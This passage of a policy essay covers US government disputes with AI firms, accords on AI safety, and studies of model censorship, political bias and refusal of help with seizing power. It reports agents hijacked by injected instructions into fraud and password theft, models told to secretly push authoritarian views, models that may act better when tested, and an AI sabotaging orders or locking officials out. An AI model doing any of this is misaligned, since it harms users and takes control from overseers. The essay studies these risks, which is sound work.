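Hours after the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted the use of its models for "all lawful purposes". According to the excerpts OpenAI published, the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so it could appear able to weaken this restriction. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, and that later changes would not loosen the restriction.

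Critics also found the first wording on surveillance too weak. Within days the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from companies, and OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The word "intentional" could still allow an agency to collect Americans' data while looking for something else. Altman admitted that the original deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, and later apologised for the memo's tone.

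OpenAI's models were to run only on cloud servers, with its own safety software and cleared OpenAI employees involved, which could let the company notice and block some misuse. Anthropic had stricter written terms but could not see what its customer did. Technical control may well protect people better than written terms, but outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI's staff would see of secret work, or whether they would dare to intervene after what had happened to Anthropic.

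### The argument over nationalisation

On 28 February, while answering questions on X about the deal, Altman wrote that he had long thought AGI might be better built as a government project. He considered this unlikely on the current course and favoured a close partnership between governments and companies. Altman had himself founded a private laboratory to get ahead of another one, and his remark did not commit him to any action.

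In *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026), an article in his technology newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson took seriously AI companies' comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. He argued that the state could not have let a private company remain independent if it had developed nuclear weapons, and that an AI company claiming to build something as powerful should expect the same. Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warned in March that Silicon Valley was inviting nationalisation if it took people's office jobs and also refused to help the military. Karp's company sells software to the military, and he stood to gain if his competitors heeded the warning.

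Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, took the other side in his essay *Clawed* (2026). He accepted that the Pentagon could cancel a contract but regarded the attempt to destroy the supplier as an attack on private property. He reasoned that officials who can ruin a company for refusing their terms don't need to own it, and that investors will notice. His argument suggests that the United States could gain much of the power that nationalising the industry would give it, without the vote in Congress that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for half-ownership would have required.

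The dispute also provides an argument against state ownership. The public knows about the two red lines because a separate company objected and a court published the emails. If the Pentagon had owned Anthropic, Michael could have replaced Amodei, and the disagreement might have stayed internal. Thompson's point still holds, however, because a company strong enough to resist the state in every case would also be dangerous.

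### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic signed a voluntary agreement with Trump, who by then was calling all AI "super intelligence". Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its terms as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to make the agreement binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

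Officials met the signatories again on 3 December, and the White House announced a set of milestones. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The controls should detect models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the milestones deals with officials who misuse an obedient model, and a company can replace an auditor it has hired.

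On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". It is to consult groups including AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). A month later the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*).

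These bodies do not build AI, so they fall well short of the national project that Aschenbrenner predicted. But the official who leads the Force also oversees the intelligence agencies, which are among the most likely users of AI surveillance. Someone worried about a police state would prefer a chairman whose agencies had less to gain from the technology.

### The dialogue with China

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November. They also agreed on a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, and left the details to a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November.

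Bessent said after the summit that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* also gives the account of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had said, more narrowly, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

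Trump's government had thus agreed with China, in broad terms, to a limit much like one it had punished Anthropic for insisting on. The two positions are consistent if elected leaders, but not suppliers, may restrict the army. But neither government announced any way to check the other's weapons, and each can decide for itself which actions count as "major".

The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and new American restrictions on technology exports came only days before it. On the morning of the talks, Trump said he opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). An emergency channel could stop two governments from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not settle who may build a superintelligence.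 A joint halt or a shared project would need far more trust than the leaders showed.

### How the Chinese state treats its companies

No Chinese AI developer is known to have sued the army over its use of a model. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. China also has no independent court that could suspend a government order, as Judge Lin did in the United States seventeen days after Anthropic sued.

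Chinese officials also use quieter methods than public bans. In November 2020 they stopped the record share sale of the financial company Ant Group ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised regulators in a speech. The following year a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Since August 2023 companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and the influential ones must also pass a security assessment.

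DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, surprised American competitors with its cheap models in January 2025. American newspapers soon reported that Chinese officials had restricted foreign travel by some of its staff and had told other leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, but that training kept failing and the laboratory went back to American chips. These accounts depend on anonymous sources. If the Financial Times account is right, a Chinese laboratory can depart from official wishes when it has a technical excuse, which is different from refusing on principle. Other disagreements may happen in private, so a lack of public refusals does not prove that Chinese companies always obey.

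### Whether a company can refuse a state

Anthropic survived its refusal, though it claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. Anthropic had many private customers, money for two lawsuits and a new model that government agencies wanted. An independent group with one generous donor would have none of these, and the kind of designation that damaged Anthropic but did not close it could close such a group in a month.

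The military still had access to AI after the refusal. Hegseth had other suppliers, and the phase-out gave the Pentagon another six months with Claude. One company's limits on the use of its model can protect the public only if the other companies set the same limits or cannot match the model. A company with an unmatched model would have real power to refuse, but the state would then have its strongest reason to take control.

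The government did not use its harshest options. It did not invoke the Defense Production Act, so no court had to decide whether the law lets the government force a company to hand over its best model or train a new one without restrictions. Officials did not seize model weights or openly defy an injunction. The D.C. Circuit's deference in wartime suggests that judges might intervene even less if a president declared that a foreign power was weeks away from superintelligence.

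The model itself could also refuse a request. People argued for months about what Anthropic's contract allowed, but a contract cannot stop a soldier from typing a forbidden request into a system that the company cannot see. Whether Claude would have complied depended on its training, and neither court had to settle that question.

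## Tests of the values and loyalties of existing AI models

Researchers can type forbidden requests into AI models and record which ones the models refuse. These experiments bear on whether an AI takes on its builder's values, as people who fear a foreign or military AI assume. They also bear on whether an independent group can make a benevolent AI and whether outsiders can recognise it, as people who would help such a group assume.

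### How models describe politicians

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. In a new conversation, each model read its own description and rated the writer's opinion of the person on a five-point scale. This avoids asking models directly for their opinions, which is less reliable because they often change their answers when a researcher rewords the question.

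Buyl and colleagues found that American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The two groups differed in both builder and language, but the study found that each made a difference separately.

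Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with equality and the environment, while Grok, from Musk's xAI, favoured people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Baidu's model seemed to suit the Chinese market, and Alibaba's had a more international outlook. The study does not show whether the companies chose these leanings or the models picked them up from the training text. If a builder can choose a model's views, those could include a view on who should rule.

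### Censorship in Chinese models

The evidence of deliberate control is better on subjects the Chinese state censors. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models each of 145 questions about Chinese politics 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, and the American models at most 2.8%. Of the Chinese models' answers, 8% to 22% were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

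Censored Chinese training text could produce the same pattern without any order from the state. If that were the whole explanation, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. The Chinese model that refused least was released before China's rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu think the rules are probably an important cause but say their study cannot prove it.

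Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on ten models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government to set each one in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in the invented place.

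The same models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to criticise the government. Across all three settings, they refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 42% of requests to express opposition to it. Earlier research found that China's human censors also worried more about collective action than about criticism. Citizens who had to rely on such models would have less help in organising against a dictator, even if the models never did anything for the police.

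Counting refusals can understate the control over a model's answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and abroad fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. But in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English, the models avoided the request without refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek seldom refused outright, and that its final answers departed from its written reasoning most often when a question mentioned the Chinese government or contained a call to mobilise.

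*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models with questions about political figures. Models from every region, including the West, refused to answer or selectively left out information, mostly in ways tailored to the audience in the provider's own country.

### The American government's evaluation of DeepSeek

In autumn 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST says that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The rates were fairly low. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers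 and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

The center also tested whether outsiders could take over an AI agent by giving it malicious instructions while it worked. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow them than agents running on the best American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. This is a different problem from loyalty to Beijing, because anyone who can reach such an agent may be able to control it, including the enemy of an army that relies on it.

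The Trump administration ordered the comparison, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", MeriTalk reports. The center had a stake in the result, but Pan and Xu's independent study makes the center's findings on censorship easier to believe. A later NIST evaluation gave several models, including the Chinese Kimi K2 Thinking, a "CCP alignment score". In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that the center no longer published such results (Khanna, 2026).

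### Where the builder's country matters less

A model's country of origin predicts its answers much less well outside the subjects that a government censors. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States for authoritarian attitudes, such as support for harming people when an authority approves. It used 15 questionnaires designed for humans, 120 imagined situations and 1,000 ordinary writing tasks about politics. Models from authoritarian countries did not give more authoritarian answers than the rest. Grok 4.1 from the United States, EuroLLM from Europe and GigaChat from Russia stood out for high scores. In the writing tasks, which are closest to normal use, no model's rate of authoritarian answers exceeded about 8%.

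Einwiller and colleagues then added a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that a chatbot's operator can give it without users seeing. This one told the models to secretly promote authoritarian views. Fifteen of the 17 became more authoritarian. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused, and the Russian YandexGPT 5 hardly changed. For most of these models, the person who runs the AI can matter more than the company that built it. An army that bought or stole a well-meaning group's model could write its own instructions.

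Foreign propagandists may not need to control the system prompt. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) drew on more than 2,100 real operations by authoritarian states to influence opinion abroad. It found that most of the 17 models tested would help with such work at least some of the time.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 American and 12 Chinese models favor their builders' countries when users ask for help gaining power over other people. It swapped the nationalities of the user and the person or group who would lose power, and left the request otherwise unchanged. Models from both countries were slightly more willing to help take power from Americans than to help Americans take it, with a difference in refusal rates of at most 1.7 percentage points. This counts against a strong patriotic bias in the public models, although a builder might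 still train such a bias into a version it kept for itself.

A state's restrictions on speech can also affect models built in other countries. *An Export We Don't Want*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that models refused 34% of requests for political criticism of five restrictive countries and 14% of those about five free ones. Tang reports for the Associated Press that Claude would write a pamphlet against President Trump or King Charles but not against China's leader or the king of Thailand. The companies may be cautious about foreign law, or the models may have learned the habit from their training text. Fortune (2026) describes research into Chinese propaganda in a public collection of training text, but says there is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. If the training text is the cause, a state that censors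 its own internet could affect AI models that its enemies build.

### What developers promise and what their models do

Some developers have published rules against helping people seize power. According to Martorell and colleagues, Anthropic's constitution for Claude says its models should not help to concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should not erode civic participation. Anthropic's rule addresses coups more directly and covers requests from Anthropic itself. But executives who control training could remove the rule from the next model.

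In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall asked five AI models for help in 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian rulers, such as building a surveillance system or hiding an AI's faults from inspectors. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. DeepSeek agreed, for example, to design a score that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests. Other AI models graded the responses, and Hall had not yet checked their grades against those of human judges.

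These differences almost disappeared when Hall asked for routine changes to code whose authoritarian purpose was plain from the code itself. All five models complied nearly every time. GPT-5.4 repaired a database for a social credit system, and Claude added record-keeping to software that gave worse answers to a company's critics. Claude once refused to improve code for identifying dissidents, and another time it raised a concern but did the work. Officials would seldom announce that they were building a dictatorship, so the coding results may be a better guide to what would happen inside a government.

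PowerBench used milder requests that involved no harmful or illegal methods. The 24 models tested refused 14% of requests to take power from an individual and 41% of requests to take it from a whole society. Helping with such requests does not necessarily break the developers' rules, since someone who wins a promotion or an election also takes power from somebody else. The models' average refusal rates across all power-related requests ranged from 1% to 35%. Martorell and colleagues detected no overall difference between American and Chinese developers, although their data do not rule out a sizeable one.

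When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled. This is mildly encouraging for plans in which many AIs watch and restrain one another, because those AIs would have to refuse when other AIs asked for help taking power. But an AI could get around this reluctance by pretending to be human.

Both sets of tests suggest that training can make a model refuse obvious requests to help with tyranny. Benevolence requires much more, since a model that refuses to design a secret police force might still have a poor idea of what is good for people. No AI that follows CEV has been tested, because nobody has built one.

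### Why passing a test proves little

According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic now uses his scenarios to train Claude as well as to evaluate it, and newer versions of Claude have scored better. The training may well have improved Claude's behaviour, but it also makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model can learn to recognise a familiar kind of question without becoming more reliable elsewhere. Hall wants new scenarios that developers cannot see in advance.

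Some tests do not predict behaviour even when models have not been trained to pass them. Einwiller and colleagues found no relationship between models' multiple-choice answers and the authoritarian content of their writing (a correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). Answers in the models' own words correlated more strongly, at 0.65, but the comparison covered only 14 models, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.91. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025) found that models generally favoured democratic values, but it relied on survey questions and the models' opinions of world leaders. A model's preference for elected leaders on a questionnaire is weak evidence of how it would respond to orders from an unelected one.

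A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. A dishonest company could give suspected auditors a safer model than other customers get. Einwiller and colleagues mention this possibility but have seen no sign of it. Ordinary questioning could also miss a hidden loyalty that the model acts on only for one particular person.

Outside researchers cannot study the versions that matter most for a military takeover. Armed forces use some models on secret networks, with instructions the public never sees. Anthropic said in 2025 that the models it had built for national security customers refused less often when they handled classified material. That change has good reasons, since intelligence analysts have to work with secrets, but it means the military Claude may accept requests that the public one refuses. Hall says his test cannot show what someone with special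 access inside a government or an AI company could make a model do.

None of the models in these experiments had any chance of ruling, so their refusals cannot show how they would behave if nobody could stop them. A bad result is more informative than a good one, because a model that helps a stranger design a system for punishing protesters will probably help an official do the same. Anyone thinking of helping the independent group could ask it to let outsiders run unpublished tests on the exact version of the AI it plans to release, with the same instructions the AI will have in use. Passing would not prove that the AI was benevolent, but if the group refused to allow the tests, that would be a good reason not to help it.

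### The dilemma of an AI that refuses orders

Even if a developer managed to train a model that refused to serve a dictator, elected governments would have reason to object, because the model could also refuse their lawful orders. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, complained in March 2026 about depending on a supplier that wanted to insert its "policy preferences in the middle of an operation".

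Orders that would help someone seize power can look identical to legitimate ones. In Hall's example, an official asks an AI to streamline content moderation. This could be ordinary administration or the first step towards censorship, and the model often lacks the information to tell which. Suppose a government sends a model a million requests, of which 100 would help someone seize power. If the model refuses 90% of those and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, it blocks 90 abuses and about 10,000 legitimate tasks. Officials would soon demand a model that refused less. A model that refused only blatant requests would block fewer legitimate tasks, but a plotter could get past it by asking for the sort of routine coding work that all five models Hall tested accepted.

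Reason's article argues that developers should build respect for liberty into the models themselves, because regulation is too slow and no company or government deserves permanent trust. It also quotes Edward Snowden's view that people should always be able to override an AI's decision. These demands conflict, because if officials can override a model's refusals, a dictator's officials can too. But without any override, a model that misjudges an emergency may leave a democratic government unable to respond.

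Someone also has to decide which orders count as illegitimate. Leaving the choice to the developer is open to the objection the Pentagon made to Anthropic, and a president could change the definition before seizing power. A legislature could write the rules in public and let courts hear disputes, which would give the model's refusals a democratic basis. That works best for clear cases, such as an order to arrest members of parliament without a warrant, and less well in a constitutional crisis of the kind Forethought describes.

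The dilemma is less severe if the model can only decline to help. Officials can then do the work themselves or ask someone else, so the government keeps its authority even if the work is delayed. A model that sabotaged orders it disliked, or locked officials out of their own systems, would be exercising power over them, and its mistakes would be much harder to correct.

If nobody else can do an AI's work, even a simple refusal by the AI amounts to a veto. A government that had replaced its soldiers and clerks with one AI would have to accept the AI's judgement or retrain it to obey. An elected government that kept enough trained people to manage without the AI could live with its refusals, and a would-be dictator who retrained the AI would still have to deal with those people.

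## What the public and experts say

Voters can refuse to fund a national AI project, and people are more likely to willingly obey a powerful AI if they think its owner has a right to run it. Surveys are good evidence about both, but poor evidence about which builder is safe, because respondents know no more than other outsiders about whom an AI will obey. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) argues that even technically sound rules for AI may meet resistance if the public distrusts the institution that enforces them.

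### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The widest recent survey is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Between January and April 2025 Pew questioned 28,333 adults in 24 countries and another 3,605 in the United States. It asked how much they trusted each of four powers to regulate AI effectively: their own country, the European Union (EU), the United States and China. These are the percentages who answered "a lot" or "some":

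| Respondents in | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| Median of 25 countries | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

Those figures are awkward for Forethought's draft treaty, which would give the United States 52% of the voting shares in a joint AGI project. Pew Research Center surveyed seven of the eight other founding countries. South Korea was the only one where a majority trusted the United States to regulate AI (58%). In the other six, the share ranged from 30% in Australia to 41% in Japan. Majorities in six of the seven trusted the EU, which is not one of the founders. Allied governments would have to defend an American voting majority to a sceptical public. They might still join,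 since the survey asked about regulating AI rather than building it, and governments sometimes sign treaties their voters dislike.

People seem to be judging these powers in general rather than their record on AI. Pew Research Center found that in Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted it to do so, compared with 15% on the left. A change of US president could therefore shift these figures a lot without making any AI safer. Pew did not survey China, so its data don't show whom Chinese people trust.

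### Whom Americans trust to build and run it

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans whom they trusted to build AI and, separately, whom they trusted to manage it. Their report, published by the research centre GovAI (2019), found that respondents most trusted the US military and universities to build AI. They trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage it. The military is part of the government, so the answers depended heavily on which part of the state, and which task, the question named. A later survey found that AI researchers had little trust in national militaries and much more in international and scientific organisations.

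Sargent and colleagues at the RAND Corporation came closer to asking who should hold the most powerful AI. In March and April 2025 they asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above. The most popular answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion, but it could also mean that someone distrusts every builder on the list. More than half of those who chose another answer picked one of the two partnerships.

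The same respondents cared about national advantage, and 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least six out of ten. Those more worried about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, while those who thought monitoring AI was more important leaned towards a multinational partnership. A government could therefore gain support for a purely national project by talking about China, whether or not China was close to winning.

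In autumn 2026, few Americans wanted to leave AI to companies alone. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for the companies. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This result doesn't show whether they would accept a superintelligence built by the government.

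The people who would run a government project are not popular on AI either. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

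Wording matters so much in polls about an AI race that supporters and opponents can each cite a majority. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of 2,051 adults interviewed between 16 and 18 September thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended two days later, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Someone can want both, but Reuters/Ipsos made people choose.

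The CBS poll also found that more people worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI models acting harmfully on their own. This matches the view that an AI's owner is more to be feared than the AI itself, though public agreement doesn't prove that view correct.

### Whether people would accept rule by an AI

IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in January 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) reports that one in four Europeans preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country, and that the share was one in three in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands.

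In a second survey, conducted in 2020 and reported in IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, 51% of Europeans favoured a milder proposal than the title suggests. According to Pérez-Ortiz, in *Will AI replace policymakers?*, respondents were asked about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm that would have access to people's data in order to maximise their interests. The algorithm would sit beside human members, whom voters could still remove. The two surveys asked such different questions that the rise from 25% to 51% can't be read as a change of mind.

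The wording also assumes that the algorithm works for the respondent, which nobody can verify in advance. At most, the 51% shows how popular an AI legislator might be if everyone already knew it was benevolent. Opinion also varied widely between countries. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports a sample of 2,769 people in 11 countries, with 69% against the idea in Britain, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany. These were the three countries where support for AI decisions had been highest in 2019. The other 31% in Britain were in favour, so the published figures apparently include nobody who was unsure.

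More recent surveys measure whether people think an AI would make good decisions separately from whether they want it to decide. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that collects public views on AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. About 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, and 8.4% wanted another person to do so. Almost half wanted to make the decision themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues.

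When the project then asked people to suppose that AI decided more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. These answers are close to Pettit's objection that a benevolent master is still a master. If they are typical, a guardian AI would lack consent even if it could prove it was wise. They may not be typical, because the project recruits online and does not claim to represent any country, and 67% of participants were under 35. The project also did not ask whether people would accept rule by an AI to prevent a catastrophe, which is how its defenders usually justify it.

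Another of the project's figures may be unreliable. Its research director, Zarinah Agnew, also says 37% of people believe AI could make better decisions than government representatives. But the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, puts agreement at 58% when the comparison is with local elected representatives. Different wording or a different way of counting might account for the gap, but the review does not explain it. It also reports that 28% thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome, which is a large group of potential helpers for an AI that wanted them.

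People also trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. Agnew reports that 36.9% distrusted AI companies, while 15.5% distrusted AI chatbots. This distinction is hard to justify, since the company trains the chatbot and can quickly change its behaviour. A builder the public distrusts might still gain a following through a friendly product.

### Support for strong leaders and military rule

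Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a worldwide electorate partly because of a survey in 24 countries. Forethought says 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. The source appears to be Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which surveyed 27,285 adults outside the United States and 3,576 inside it in early 2023.

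Pew reports a median of 31% across all 24 countries, ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India, and does not give a figure of 64%. Forethought also gives 31%, but for the likely coalition alone. Forethought does not explain how it calculated 64%, but weighting each country by population would produce about that number. India has roughly two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, so it would contribute about 34 of the 64 points. Weighting by population is reasonable for estimating how a world electorate might vote, but the result then depends mostly on India, and the survey left out China, Pakistan and most of Africa.

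The footnotes reproduced in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* list the likely members as the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Many people in these countries support strong leaders or military rule. The Independent gives Pew's figures as 32% in the United States, 37% in Britain and 47% among Britons with below-median incomes.

Pew counted anyone who approved of military rule, a strong leader who "can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts", or both. Median support was 26% for the strong leader and 15% for military rule, according to Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024). Respondents rated each system separately and could approve of several. A median of 77% also called representative democracy a good system, and 58% said the same of rule by experts instead of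 elected officials. When Pew asked in an open question how to improve democracy, no more than 1% of respondents in any country proposed replacing it.

Many people who approve of a strong leader therefore also approve of elections, and may have in mind a politician they already like. They were answering about their own country, so an Indian's support for a strong Indian prime minister does not imply support for rule by a foreign general with a superintelligence. The survey gives some reason to fear that voters would tolerate a leader who dismantled the safeguards on an AI project, but much less reason to think that they would vote for a global police state.

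### Estimates of permanent dictatorship

The probabilities quoted in this debate mostly refer to different events. Caplan's 5% estimate for a lasting totalitarian world government covers the next thousand years, while the 80,000 Hours estimate covers roughly the next century and includes regimes that rule only part of the world. Neither estimate includes a dictatorship that falls after 80 years, or a small group that rules forever but leaves people's private lives alone. Permanent rule by a few people must therefore be at least as likely as permanent totalitarianism, and could be much more likely.

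80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses:

- a 25% chance that technology makes it possible to entrench a regime;
- a 25% chance that someone tries;
- a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds.

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 0.3%. The third is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. Someone who put the first two at 50% and the third at 20% would get 5%, without believing anything very strange. 80,000 Hours calls its estimates rough and says it knows of nobody who works only on this problem.

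Caplan's conditional estimates, which 80,000 Hours also quotes, are more useful than his overall figure. He puts the risk at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the thousand years, and at 25% if it falls to one. His overall estimate of 5% therefore implies that he thinks the chance of a single world state is at most 20%, since a higher chance would by itself push the total above 5%.

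Caplan's 25% is higher because it includes cases where a totalitarian power creates the world state by conquering everyone else, so it doesn't follow that founding a world government multiplies the danger by 250. The risk could be lower than his average for a federation formed by treaty and higher for a world state imposed by an army. His estimates still reflect a strong view that independent countries protect one another, and anyone planning a benevolent singleton would have to answer it.

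Forethought's note uses a deliberately simple model, which assumes a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses or is malevolent. If the leaders of four countries would all have to cooperate to make an AGI project autocratic, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This calculation assumes that the leaders' characters are unrelated, but the same war or economic crisis could bring similar leaders to power in several allied countries. If one crisis had a 5% chance of doing that in all four, the risk would be at least 5%, about thirty times the model's figure.

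Estimates of human extinction are about a different risk. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. That is over thirty times the 80,000 Hours figure for permanent totalitarianism within a century. But the two numbers come from different people using different methods, so the ratio is of little use for judging which danger is greater. Estimates of both risks from a single forecaster, over the same period and with the same definitions, would be a better guide.

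## Calculating the choice when the builder is unknown

The published estimates of extinction and permanent dictatorship are not comparable, so nobody can use them to calculate which builder is safest. A calculation with invented probabilities, like the one below, still shows which beliefs the decision depends on.

### Comparing three builders

Give extinction a value of 0 and a good future a value of 1. A global police state has the value *v*, which is negative for anyone who thinks it would be worse than extinction. Let *a* be the chance that a project's AI is aligned, and assume that an unaligned AI causes extinction. Let *b* be the chance that the people who control an aligned AI use it well, and assume that otherwise they create a police state. If the project wins, its expected value is

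*a*[*b* + (1 − *b*)*v*].

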